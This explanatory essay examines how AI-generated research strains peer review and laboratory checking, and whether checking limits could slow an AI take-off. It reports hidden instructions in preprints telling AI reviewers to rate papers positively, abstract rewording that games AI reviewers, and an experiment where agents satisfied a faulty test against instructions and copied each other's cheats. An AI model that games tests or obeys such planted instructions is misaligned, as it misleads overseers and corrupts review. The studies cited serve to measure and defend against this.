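Progress on famous problems hasn't relieved the pressure on conference organisers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a field close to pure mathematics. It received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. For 2027, the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or many more if it did nothing. It introduced new rules, but the public list of submissions still reached 1,665.

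The committee has 99 members, so there are about 17 papers per member. If every paper needs three readers, the conference needs almost 5,000 readings, though outside reviewers share the work. Other conferences have the same problem. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions rose by 50% at one theory conference and 66% at another, while those to ICLR, the machine-learning conference, tripled to 60,000.

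The committee worries partly about quality, because AI lets people write papers on important problems without knowing the field or its standards. But in the reform proposal *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) observes that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major conferences. In that case, rejecting weak papers won't be enough, because places for talks and people's attention are both limited.

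STOC also exists to bring researchers together, and the committee does not want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers, so it requires authors to explain each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes, with at least one author visible. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides but require a person to give the talk. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

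The videos may help with the problem in Achim's model, where papers become so easy to produce that effort no longer distinguishes authors. AI has not yet made it easy for people to give a clear talk about a proof they don't understand. People who understand the proof need much less effort, and a useful signal requires that difference. The videos also need not take much of reviewers' time. Reviewers don't have to watch any of the roughly 700 hours, and they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

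That last rule makes screening easy but could also make it unfair, because an author who speaks badly may still have a sound proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, likes that the videos test understanding and add some friction. He worries that they will hurt people whose first language isn't English, and hopes that reviewers will concentrate on the papers.

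Other rules limit each author to five submissions, require authors' names, and make the papers public. Fortnow thinks the limit could hurt students whose supervisor is on many papers. Because the papers aren't confidential, reviewers can use AI to help check them. Nobody knows how many submissions STOC would have received under its old rules, so the increase doesn't show that the new rules failed.

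### Many hypotheses, few experiments

Laboratory scientists can't check a hypothesis with a proof checker like Lean. Google DeepMind describes AI agents as "conjecture machines", which make ideas plentiful while tests remain slow and costly. The company is developing such agents and has an interest in showing that they work, but it still presents the shortage of tests as a serious obstacle.

One of its agents, Co-Scientist, generates hypotheses, criticises them and ranks them. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Before they published the answer, he gave Co-Scientist the problem. Within two days it returned five explanations and ranked the team's own first. In that explanation, the bacteria acquire tails from viruses, which let them move between host species.

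Penadés could judge the five explanations immediately because he already had the experimental results. A team without them would have had five plausible ideas and no proof of any. Google DeepMind writes that the insight would have saved his team years. It might have, by sending them to the right experiment first, but they would still have had to do the experiment. The ranking mattered because a team testing the five one at a time in random order would have needed three tests on average to reach the right one.

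Scientists may also have to check an AI's reasoning for errors before any experiment begins. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leaders of the Co-Scientist project, says that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate everything. It may take a scientist with deep expertise to catch the error before it wastes months in the laboratory. Natarajan would like AI to provide a confidence estimate for each part of a hypothesis, as AlphaFold does for each part of a protein structure. AlphaFold's estimates help biologists see where they need other methods. Google DeepMind considers estimating confidence in open-ended reasoning an unsolved problem.

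### Fewer tests for each success

A test by Gary Peltz at Stanford University shows how AI might reduce laboratory work. Peltz was looking for existing drugs that could treat liver fibrosis, scarring that leads to 1.4 million deaths from cirrhosis a year. He chose two candidates from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. Peltz then tested all five on live human liver cells.

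| | Drugs tested | Successes | Tests per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltz's choices | 2 | 0 | No success |
| Co-Scientist's choices | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| All five | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The two successful drugs blocked the scarring and helped liver cells regenerate. In the terms of Agrawal and colleagues' model, AI may have raised γ, the chance that a candidate passes its test. If a laboratory normally needed ten tests to find one drug that worked, and AI reduced that to 1.5, the same number of tests would find almost seven times as many working drugs.

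But five drugs are too few to establish such a difference. If two of the five were going to work regardless of who chose them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three choices 30% of the time by chance. Two successes out of three are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Google DeepMind also selected the example, and it doesn't report how often Co-Scientist's suggestions have failed for other scientists. A fair comparison would need many more candidates from both sources, tested by people who don't know which source each came from.

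Success in liver cells is also an early step. A drug still has to work in patients, and trials usually take years. If AI triples the number of drugs that pass the cell test, trial teams will have three times as many candidates to consider. Even if the extra drugs were as promising as the earlier ones, the number of new treatments would rise much less than the number of successful cell tests until trials expanded too.

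### What automated laboratories can speed up

Robots offer a more direct way to run more experiments. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in laboratories where machines do much of the physical work. Governments are funding them too. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a network of such laboratories, and Britain already has an £81 million centre for materials research.

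An automated laboratory can work at night and run many experiments side by side, but it can't make cells grow faster. Suppose cells take three weeks to respond to a drug, and a laboratory buys robots that let it test 100 drugs at once instead of ten. The first results still take three weeks, and a project that needs six rounds of testing, each based on the last, still takes at least 18 weeks.

Automation is therefore most useful when scientists can test many candidates at the same time, as in a search for a new catalyst. It helps less when each experiment depends on the one before. In that case, better hypotheses could save more time than robots, because scientists would need fewer rounds. If AI cut the six rounds to four, the project would take 12 weeks, even in an ordinary laboratory.

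Measured gains can also be modest, as with the robotic system for making compounds that Hebenstreit and colleagues described. Google DeepMind describes automated laboratories as expensive, suitable for only some fields and at an early stage. They can relieve a shortage of staff or equipment, but for now they are far from being able to check results in biology the way Lean checks proofs in mathematics.

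### When would crowded facilities slow research down?

Many scientists already struggle to get time in shared facilities, and Google DeepMind expects AI to make the shortage worse. But a longer queue doesn't slow the facility, just as extra lanes don't slow the toll booth in Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison. The field loses nothing as long as the experiments are as good as before.

Research could slow if assessing requests for experiments took up staff time. In an invented example, a facility's staff have 4,000 hours a year. They spend two hours assessing each request and 38 hours on each experiment they run. Before AI, they received 100 requests and ran them all. With AI, scientists might send ten times as many requests, better ones, or both.

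| | Before AI | Better requests | More and better requests | More requests, no better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours spent assessing them | 200 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Experiments run | 100 | 100 | 53 | 53 |
| Experiments that succeed | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| **Successes a year** | **10** | **30** | **16** | **5** |

When requests increase in both number and quality, research speeds up, but by much less than it would if the staff had only 100 good requests to read. When there are more requests of the old quality, the facility produces half as many successes as it did before AI. It would need a success rate of 19% to match its output before AI.

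The staff could avoid that slowdown quite easily. They could choose 100 requests by lottery, read only those, and get their ten successes back. Or they could read all 1,000 and pick the best 53, which should be more promising than typical requests. If good judgement raised the success rate from 10% to more than 19%, reading them all would be worth the time. Crowding would cause a lasting slowdown only if the staff kept assessing every request and were still bad at picking the good ones. This could happen if AI made weak proposals hard to tell from strong ones, as it has with papers.

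Money could have a similar effect. Google DeepMind expects junior scientists to worry that institutions will pay for AI instead of staff. If a laboratory spent 20% of its experiment budget on AI, it could run 20% fewer experiments and would need a success rate 25% higher than before to get the same number of successes. AI would easily achieve that if Peltz's result were typical. But if AI mostly helped scientists write more proposals, the laboratory would have more ideas and could test fewer of them.

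We don't know whether any real facility has reached that point. Google DeepMind gives no figures for waiting times, and its examples don't show whether experiments suggested by AI generally succeed more often than the ones they displace. Facilities could easily find out by recording which requests came from AI, how long staff spent on them and how the experiments turned out.

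## Can AI do the checking?

The case for a slowdown assumes that AI reduces the work of producing research more than the work of checking it. If AI became equally good at checking, the backlog would shrink and any slowdown would end. In Achim's model, better checking tools never reduce verified knowledge.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, describe the race between production and checking with a single ratio:

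verification pressure = number of claims × cost of settling one claim / checking capacity

When the pressure is above 1, reviewers can properly check only 1 divided by the pressure of the claims, as a share of the total. They judge the rest by easily seen signs, such as polish. Suppose reviewers in a field could just manage to check every claim before AI, and then the number of claims triples. They can now properly check only a third of them. If AI also cuts the work of settling a claim to a third of what it was, they can check them all again.

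The model also shows how much the missing checks matter. If q is the share of claims that reviewers check, and r is the variance of the errors in their cheap judgements divided by the variance of true quality, then:

correlation between scores and true quality = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

With r at 4, the correlation falls from 1 when reviewers check everything to 0.6 when they check a third. You et al. conclude that AI should produce evidence that people can inspect, such as the result of running a paper's code. A program that only predicts a human reviewer's score gives a verdict without checking the work.

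There are four main ways to check research with AI.

| Method | What goes in | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI review | The manuscript | Whether the methods and arguments support the claims | Invented data, the importance of the work |
| A second model as critic | A piece of work and the first model's verdict on it | Whether the first model made a mistake | Mistakes that both models make |
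| Automatic rerunning | Data and code | Whether the published numbers come out again | Bad data, an unsuitable analysis |
| Formal checking | Assumptions and reasoning in a language such as Lean | Whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions | False assumptions |

### An AI review for every paper

In a survey reported by *Nature* and cited in *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), 57% of about 1,600 academics said they used AI in peer review. The largest official trial of AI reviews took place at AAAI's 2026 conference, where every paper under full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026).

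The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. The whole job took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each rating a review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with their biggest lead, 0.67 points, in identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more unhelpful suggestions and more technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and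 49% that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. People chose whether to respond, and they knew which reviews came from AI.

A test with planted errors is more informative than opinions. Biswas and colleagues had an AI model insert 783 flaws into papers from the previous year's conference. A single simple prompt caught 43% of them, and the full system caught 64%. The full system did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%). The test did not measure false alarms, which would take up authors' and editors' time. Verma notes that the system ran on GPT-5, so a current model might do better.

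The trial can't show how much human work AI saves, because the AI reviews didn't replace any human ones. They may even have added to the work, since some people complained about their length.

### Better comments, unreliable verdicts

Newer models may already write better reviews than well-paid experts. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI and human reviews of 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen reviewers to comment on drafts. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews, and GPT-5.5, from a different company, compared them with the human reviews without being told which were which. Former journal editors also judged a sample. The AI reviews did better on every criterion, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate.

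King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after an AI review. The service also asks reviewers to help the author rather than decide whether a journal should publish the paper. Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts, in which editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

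AI has been much less reliable when asked for a verdict. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference on computational linguistics. Four accepted nearly all of them, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. These rates are comparable only if the 137 manuscripts were typical of those submissions. Verma also gave the models no target acceptance rate. But a reviewer that accepts nearly everything is no use for screening, even if its comments are helpful.

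### Writing for the AI reviewer

Authors can also learn what an AI reviewer rates highly. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026), a Science News article from July, presents AI as a possible solution to the crisis in peer review, but one with its own problems. Research from June shows how little effort it can take to fool such tools.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 papers, 80 of which conferences had rejected, in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026). They used AI to reword only the abstracts. For about 38% of the rejected papers, at least one rewording clearly raised the AI reviewer's score. Their average rise was 1.31 points out of ten with one reviewing model and 0.88 with another. Rewording an abstract took about five minutes and cost $1. The effect often carried over to other models, so an author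 would not need to know which one a journal used.

Both main reviewing models were small and cheap, and a larger model might be harder to fool. Some of the rewordings also exaggerated the results, which a human reader might notice. But the AI reviewers raised their scores for soundness too, even though the experiments had not changed.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that today's AI systems should not produce reviews, partly because having AI rewrite a whole paper raises its scores significantly. *No Hidden Prompts Needed! You Can Game AI Peer Review* (2026) describes the gains from rewriting a whole paper as limited, but finds that changes to presentation alone can raise scores. *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral* (Liu and Tan, 2026) reports a cruder method: in July 2025, 18 arXiv preprints were found to contain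 hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive. Software can find hidden text, but a reworded abstract is harder to catch because it looks like ordinary editing.

Good writing sways human reviewers too, but an author can test a paper on an AI model twenty times before submitting it, and no human reviewer would agree to read it that often.

### Screening 1,000 claims

Even an accurate checker leaves people with work to do if most of what it checks is wrong. Suppose AI produces 1,000 claims, of which 10 are true, and a checker is right 95% of the time on true and false claims alike. On average, it passes 9.5 of the true claims and 49.5 of the 990 false ones, so about 16% of the 59 claims it passes are true.

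Someone still has to check those 59 claims, but that is far less work than checking 1,000. Checking time may not fall as much as the number of claims, because the false claims that got past the checker are probably the hardest to recognise. If each of the 59 took three times as long to check as an average claim, the work would fall by 82% instead of 94%. The checker also wrongly rejects an average of one true claim in every 2,000 claims checked, and nobody would notice without going through the rejected claims.

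The result depends heavily on how many of the claims are true. If 500 of the 1,000 were true, the same checker would pass 500 claims, and 95% of those would be true. A researcher might then reasonably use many of them without checking them again.

The human workload also depends on how many claims there are. Suppose claims become easier to produce and another 9,000 are added, all false. The checker now passes 509 claims, of which only 2% are true. To keep the human workload at 59 claims, it would have to reject about 99.5% of the false ones. So as the number of false claims grows, a checker has to keep improving just to hold the workload steady.

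No AI reviewer has shown 95% accuracy on whole papers. If a checker caught only 64% of the false claims, as AAAI's system did with planted flaws, it would pass about 370 of the original 1,000 claims, and under 3% of those would be true. The next table shows what happens to the 1,000 claims if authors learn to fool the checker, or if a second, equally accurate checker examines everything the first one passes.

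| How the claims are checked | Claims passed | True claims among them | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 59.0 | 9.5 | 16% |
| One checker, but authors get 20% of false claims past it | 207.5 | 9.5 | 5% |
| Two checkers whose errors are unrelated | 11.5 | 9.0 | 78% |
| Two checkers, where the second wrongly passes half of the false claims that fooled the first | 33.8 | 9.0 | 27% |

A second checker is much more valuable if it makes different mistakes from the first.

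### One model criticises another

Researchers can ask a model to criticise its own work or another model's. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* describes a case in cryptography where self-criticism worked. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev had posted a paper on SNARGs, which are very short proofs that a computer has done a long calculation correctly. They thought they had built one for a very wide range of problems using only a standard, well-tested assumption, which would have been a major breakthrough.

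An internal Google model reviewed the paper, checked its review for mistakes and for problems it had made up, revised it, and then checked and revised it again. It noticed that a construction in the paper did not fully satisfy its definition. The construction uses random numbers to make a short digest of a longer proof. The definition required two proofs that matched in a certain way to give the same digest for every choice of random numbers, but the construction achieved this only for almost every choice. An attacker could look for the rare exceptions and use one to forge a proof of something false.

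Two other cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, confirmed that the flaw was fatal. Guan and Yogev accepted this, added a warning to their paper and helped write the case study.

The model had also raised some less relevant issues, which the experts had to sort through. Still, they had a specific mismatch to check, which is much easier than searching a long proof for an unknown error. AI criticism can therefore save a lot of time even if many of its objections are wrong. But if the model had found nothing, the experts would have had little reason to trust the proof. A single success also doesn't show how often the method misses a fatal flaw or reports one that isn't there.

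Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, argue that agreement between AI models does not count as independent verification. A model that raises objections to an idea in the same conversation that produced it may also take the idea's premise for granted. They accept that a model's criticism of its own work can help locate errors, but want researchers to check important claims against something outside the conversation, such as a source, a test or an observation.

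AI reviewers seem to produce similar reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared human and AI reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR and found a "hivemind effect", with AI reviewers agreeing too much both on individual papers and across papers. PulseAugur's *GPT-5.2 shows expert-level performance in scientific peer review* summarises a study of 82 papers in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours on the evaluation. The AI reviews were competitive with those of the best human reviewers, but points made by different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for human reviewers.

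Two good reviewers should both notice an obvious error, so overlap is not always bad. The screening example depends on whether the two models miss the same errors, which these figures don't measure directly. Researchers could measure this by planting errors and counting how many both models miss.

### Rerunning the analysis

A computer can rerun a paper's code without being swayed by its prose. Liu and Tan suggest that AI reviewers could also recalculate statistics, compare figures with the reported results, and look for test data that had leaked into a model's training. These checks only work if authors share their data and code. Most of the biomedical authors in Kapoor and Narayanan's example did not, even after promising to.

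Without shared code, an AI agent has to rebuild the analysis and may introduce errors of its own. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes a recent dispute in economics over one such reanalysis. An anonymous author had two AI agents, one based on Claude and one on ChatGPT, redo analyses by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and had a third agent check the results. The author published a list of supposed problems, which the economist Tyler Cowen publicised on his blog. Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job.

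The author did not share the audit's code or data, so nobody could check it. It might be right, but readers had to either trust three AI agents or do a third analysis themselves. Automatic rerunning can therefore add to the work of checking. Someone can now produce a long list of objections with little effort and leave the original authors to answer it. Kelkar expects AI-driven review to produce "more heat than light" unless scientific publishing changes. If auditors had to publish their code, other people could at least find out quickly which objections were valid.

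### Formal checking outside mathematics

*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) tries to bring Lean's strict checking to other sciences. An AI agent proposes a mathematical model of a problem, lists its assumptions and derives an answer, and Lean checks every step of the derivation. A person reads only the assumptions and the conclusion, and sends them back if they are unsuitable.

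One task was to predict the colour of the next ball drawn from a box of 50, after ten black balls had come out. The answer depends on whether each ball goes back into the box. A person might take that for granted, but in Lean it has to be written down. Medvedev and colleagues give another example of a hidden assumption, in which 40 plus 40 can make 100 in a gym because the bar's weight counts too.

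Two agents, based on different companies' models, each completed four tasks. One was the box of balls, and the others were estimating the number of fish in a lake, deciding when to salt heating water and predicting how coffee cools. A typical proof was about 300 lines long, and the human checker had to read about 30 of them. In the most demanding case, the checker read 97 of 428 lines and reviewed the work six times.

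Reading a tenth of the lines may take more than a tenth of the effort, because the assumptions are the part that requires scientific judgement. The tasks were also tiny compared with real research. In the coffee example, Lean can confirm that a prediction follows from a law of cooling, but not that the law describes this particular cup. Data can't formally prove a general theory unless scientists first assume something about how the data arose. Formal checking could therefore remove reasoning errors from many fields, but most of the uncertainty in a biology experiment would remain.

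### Cheating that spreads despite a good reviewer

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's work, so they could copy bad work from each other. Checking may then have to do more than catch it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) investigated this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

The agents had to solve programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. They cheated 94% of the time when they saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed, and 4% of the time when they saw only honest work.

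Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the record, almost all marked as rejected, and their code still showed agents a way to pass the test. Of the 172 agents who saw the cheats, 59 went on to cheat themselves.

In the screening example, a checker's job ends when it rejects a false claim, but in a team of agents, a rejected shortcut can lead to more shortcuts that also need catching. Hiding rejected work from other agents might help, although Vaid did not test that. Warnings did help in one experiment, where 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single cheat, but only 12 did after an honest agent had posted a warning about the faulty test, and two did after a second warning.

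Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so copying isn't inevitable. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Nobody yet knows how often research agents find or copy such shortcuts in ordinary scientific work.

### Is AI review necessary, and must people have the last word?

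Liu and Tan argue that peer review will collapse without help from AI. They extend Bergstrom and Gross's model, in which overloaded reviewers make more mistakes, which encourages authors to submit weak papers. In Liu and Tan's version, the variance of reviewers' errors stays at a base level until submissions exceed capacity, and then grows:

error variance = base variance × (1 + α × (submissions / capacity − 1))

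Here α determines how quickly overload makes reviews worse. As writing gets easier, submissions rise gradually at first. Beyond a certain point, they jump and almost everyone submits. The table shows some of Liu and Tan's scenarios, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Scenario | Authors who submit | Average quality of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 53% | 0.447 |
| Much cheaper writing, slightly worse reviews | 99.9% | 0.346 |
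| Somewhat cheaper writing, more accurate reviews | 70% | 0.422 |
| Almost no change in writing costs, much more accurate reviews | 46% | 0.481 |

Once the system has collapsed, even doubling the number of reviewers doesn't restore it. Reviewers with enough time still make some mistakes, and when submitting takes so little effort, even a small chance of acceptance attracts weak papers. Roughly halving the base variance of reviewers' errors does restore it. Liu and Tan conclude that AI should make reviews more accurate, not just faster.

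"Collapse" is a strong word for the second scenario. The average quality of accepted papers falls by 23% to 0.346, which is still above the average of 0.286 for all papers in the distribution that Liu and Tan assume. They chose the numbers for illustration and did not fit them to a real conference, so the model doesn't show how close any conference is to the tipping point.

The model also doesn't show that AI is the only remedy, since a high enough submission fee would discourage weak papers too. Liu and Tan object that fees burden researchers who have less money and that limits on submissions don't make reviews more accurate. Those are reasons to prefer AI review, but they don't make it necessary.

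The model also assumes that AI reduces reviewers' errors, which is the point in dispute. If authors can raise their scores by rewording an abstract, AI reviews could become less accurate as more authors learn to do it. Liu and Tan suggest using several AI models to make this harder. But Li and colleagues found that rewordings aimed at one company's model could also work on another's, so using several may help less than Liu and Tan hope.

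Celik and Al-Hashimi think AI can assist with justification but can't give the final justification for its own claims, because a person has to understand a claim and take responsibility for it. They want researchers to pause before an AI contribution shapes an important decision, such as which hypothesis to test or what to claim in a paper. The researcher would examine the evidence, then record whether to accept, revise, reject or defer the contribution. They have yet to test whether this improves decisions enough to justify the time it takes.

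The two positions overlap. Liu and Tan also want people to make the final decisions on papers, and Celik and Al-Hashimi would let researchers do less checking when little is at stake. They differ mainly over how much a person must examine before deciding. An editor could take responsibility for the 59 claims in the screening example without reading the other 941, if the editor had good reason to trust the checker.

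A chemist doesn't check every temperature reading with a second thermometer, because someone has already tested the first. People could likewise test AI checkers with planted errors. To be 95% sure that a checker missed fewer than 1% of such errors, they would need to see it catch 299 in a row, whereas AAAI's system caught only 64% of errors. They would also have to repeat the test with new kinds of errors, because authors can learn how to get past the checker.

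## Does checking hold back AI research itself?

A fast take-off would begin in AI research, so the slowdown argument matters most there. A shortage of checking in other fields could slow their research while AI keeps improving, but in AI research it would slow AI's own improvement, which could look like a plateau from the outside.

### When would AI speed up its own improvement?

Forecasters often start from a simple feedback model:

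growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the quality of AI software, measured for example by how many AI researchers a fixed set of computer chips can run. R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much progress extra effort brings. It is 1 if doubling effort doubles progress, and less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find.

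Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. R then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement brings the next one sooner and growth accelerates, but if β is greater, growth slows. Now suppose people must check every result and have a fixed total number of hours to do it. Once those hours are full, R can't rise, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), which falls as A rises.

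In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might take off, gave an example with no limit on how fast papers can be checked. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months. These make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling takes four papers, but two researchers can write them in two months. The table continues the example, with each doubling needing a third more papers than the last, and adds a case in which people can check only two papers a month.

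| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed | Months without a checking limit | Months with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 4 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Fourth | 8 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

The checking limit stops the acceleration after the second doubling, but it doesn't make research slower than it was without AI. If the same people had written one paper a month themselves, the four doublings would have taken 19 months. With AI, the doublings take 11 months with the checking limit and seven without it.

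The limit on how many papers people can check a month could also rise. Each doubling needs a third more papers than the last, so the doublings would keep getting shorter if that limit rose by more than a third each time. AI that becomes twice as efficient with every doubling might well help people check papers that much faster.

### Forethought's case for a take-off

Past growth gives a rough idea of whether λ exceeds β. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the usual estimate:

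r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

In the feedback model, growth is steady only if R^λ and A^β rise equally fast, and r then equals λ/β. An r above 1 points to a take-off. For example, if efficiency doubles every six months and research effort doubles every nine, r is 1.5.

Forethought estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. It used the number of human researchers as a stand-in for research effort and concluded that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing. But Davidson said in a 2023 talk that in image recognition, the second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the first, which is barely enough for acceleration.

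Counting only people may overstate r. Davidson cited an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year. If researchers found some improvements because they had more chips for experiments, similar improvements would come more slowly in a take-off on a fixed set of chips.

Some improvements also work better in larger models, which creates a similar bias. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 calculations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 calculations to match the newer model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tested the new methods with only 10^25 calculations, they might be 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson considers a correction of this size small, but it would reduce an estimated r of 1.2 to about 0.9, so it could change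 the forecast if r is close to 1.

Forethought considers two obstacles in detail: the fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. It finds plausible ways around both. In Davidson's example, if AI researchers had made training 10,000 times as efficient, a company could train for one month instead of three and still get the benefit of a 3,333-fold improvement.

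Human checking is a separate obstacle, which Davidson mentioned in the talk. If people still had to approve decisions that affect safety, ethics or the law, they could hold back AI research even if AI thought a hundred times as fast as they did. Davidson hoped people would insist on approving these decisions.

### Can a million AI researchers work at once?

Forethought assumes in its model that more research effort always brings faster progress. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one team would, so extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell thinks only a limited number of researchers can do that at any given time. Effective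 research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current tools can coordinate.

The limit exists partly because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, as they do in a laboratory. More chips, like more robots, don't shorten such a sequence.

Human checking can make a series of experiments take much longer when each one depends on the result of the last. If each experiment takes an hour, twenty take 20 hours when a computer evaluates the results, but about 20 working days when a person approves each result the next morning, even if reading it takes only five minutes. A company could therefore have enough staff time to check every result and still lose weeks to waiting.

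Trammell's other reason is that researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work. AI researchers can share code and records instantly, a large advantage over people, but copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

What happens next depends on how fast coordination improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, Forethought's conclusion holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, take-off is slower. If it improves more slowly still, AI research may become permanently faster without continuing to accelerate. Trammell doesn't say which is most likely, because hardly anyone has measured how fast coordination improves. Researchers could test this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem,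 such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

### Which checks are cheap in AI research?

AI researchers can check much of their work by running it. Someone with an idea for improving how models are trained can train two small models, one with the change and one without, and use a computer to measure which one predicts text better.

Companies also use automatic checking to train AI. In one common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries a problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. It works best in areas like mathematics and programming, where a computer can tell whether an answer is right. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text before this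 later training. On a general index of AI capability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149, and much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning.

A small test can mislead, however. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a design change makes training 1.1 times as efficient with 10^20 calculations but four times as efficient with 10^25. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller size might discard it, but the larger test needs 100,000 times as much computing. Such tests mostly use chips, not experts' time, so more reviewers won't help if these tests hold AI research back.

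Judgement is harder to replace. Someone has to decide which experiments are worth the computing time and whether a surprising result means what it seems to. AI models are weaker at this, as Epoch AI found when it tested them on its own research tasks.

Safety may be the hardest thing to check. Even measuring the pace of AI research can take months. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. After METR had studied the company's private data for eleven weeks, much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations.

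### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a measurement that AI companies usually keep secret, pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The loss on this prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "chocolate", and the model's overall loss is the average over many such predictions. If a model always assigned the right word a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.69.

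OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically assigned probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% to the right next piece of code.

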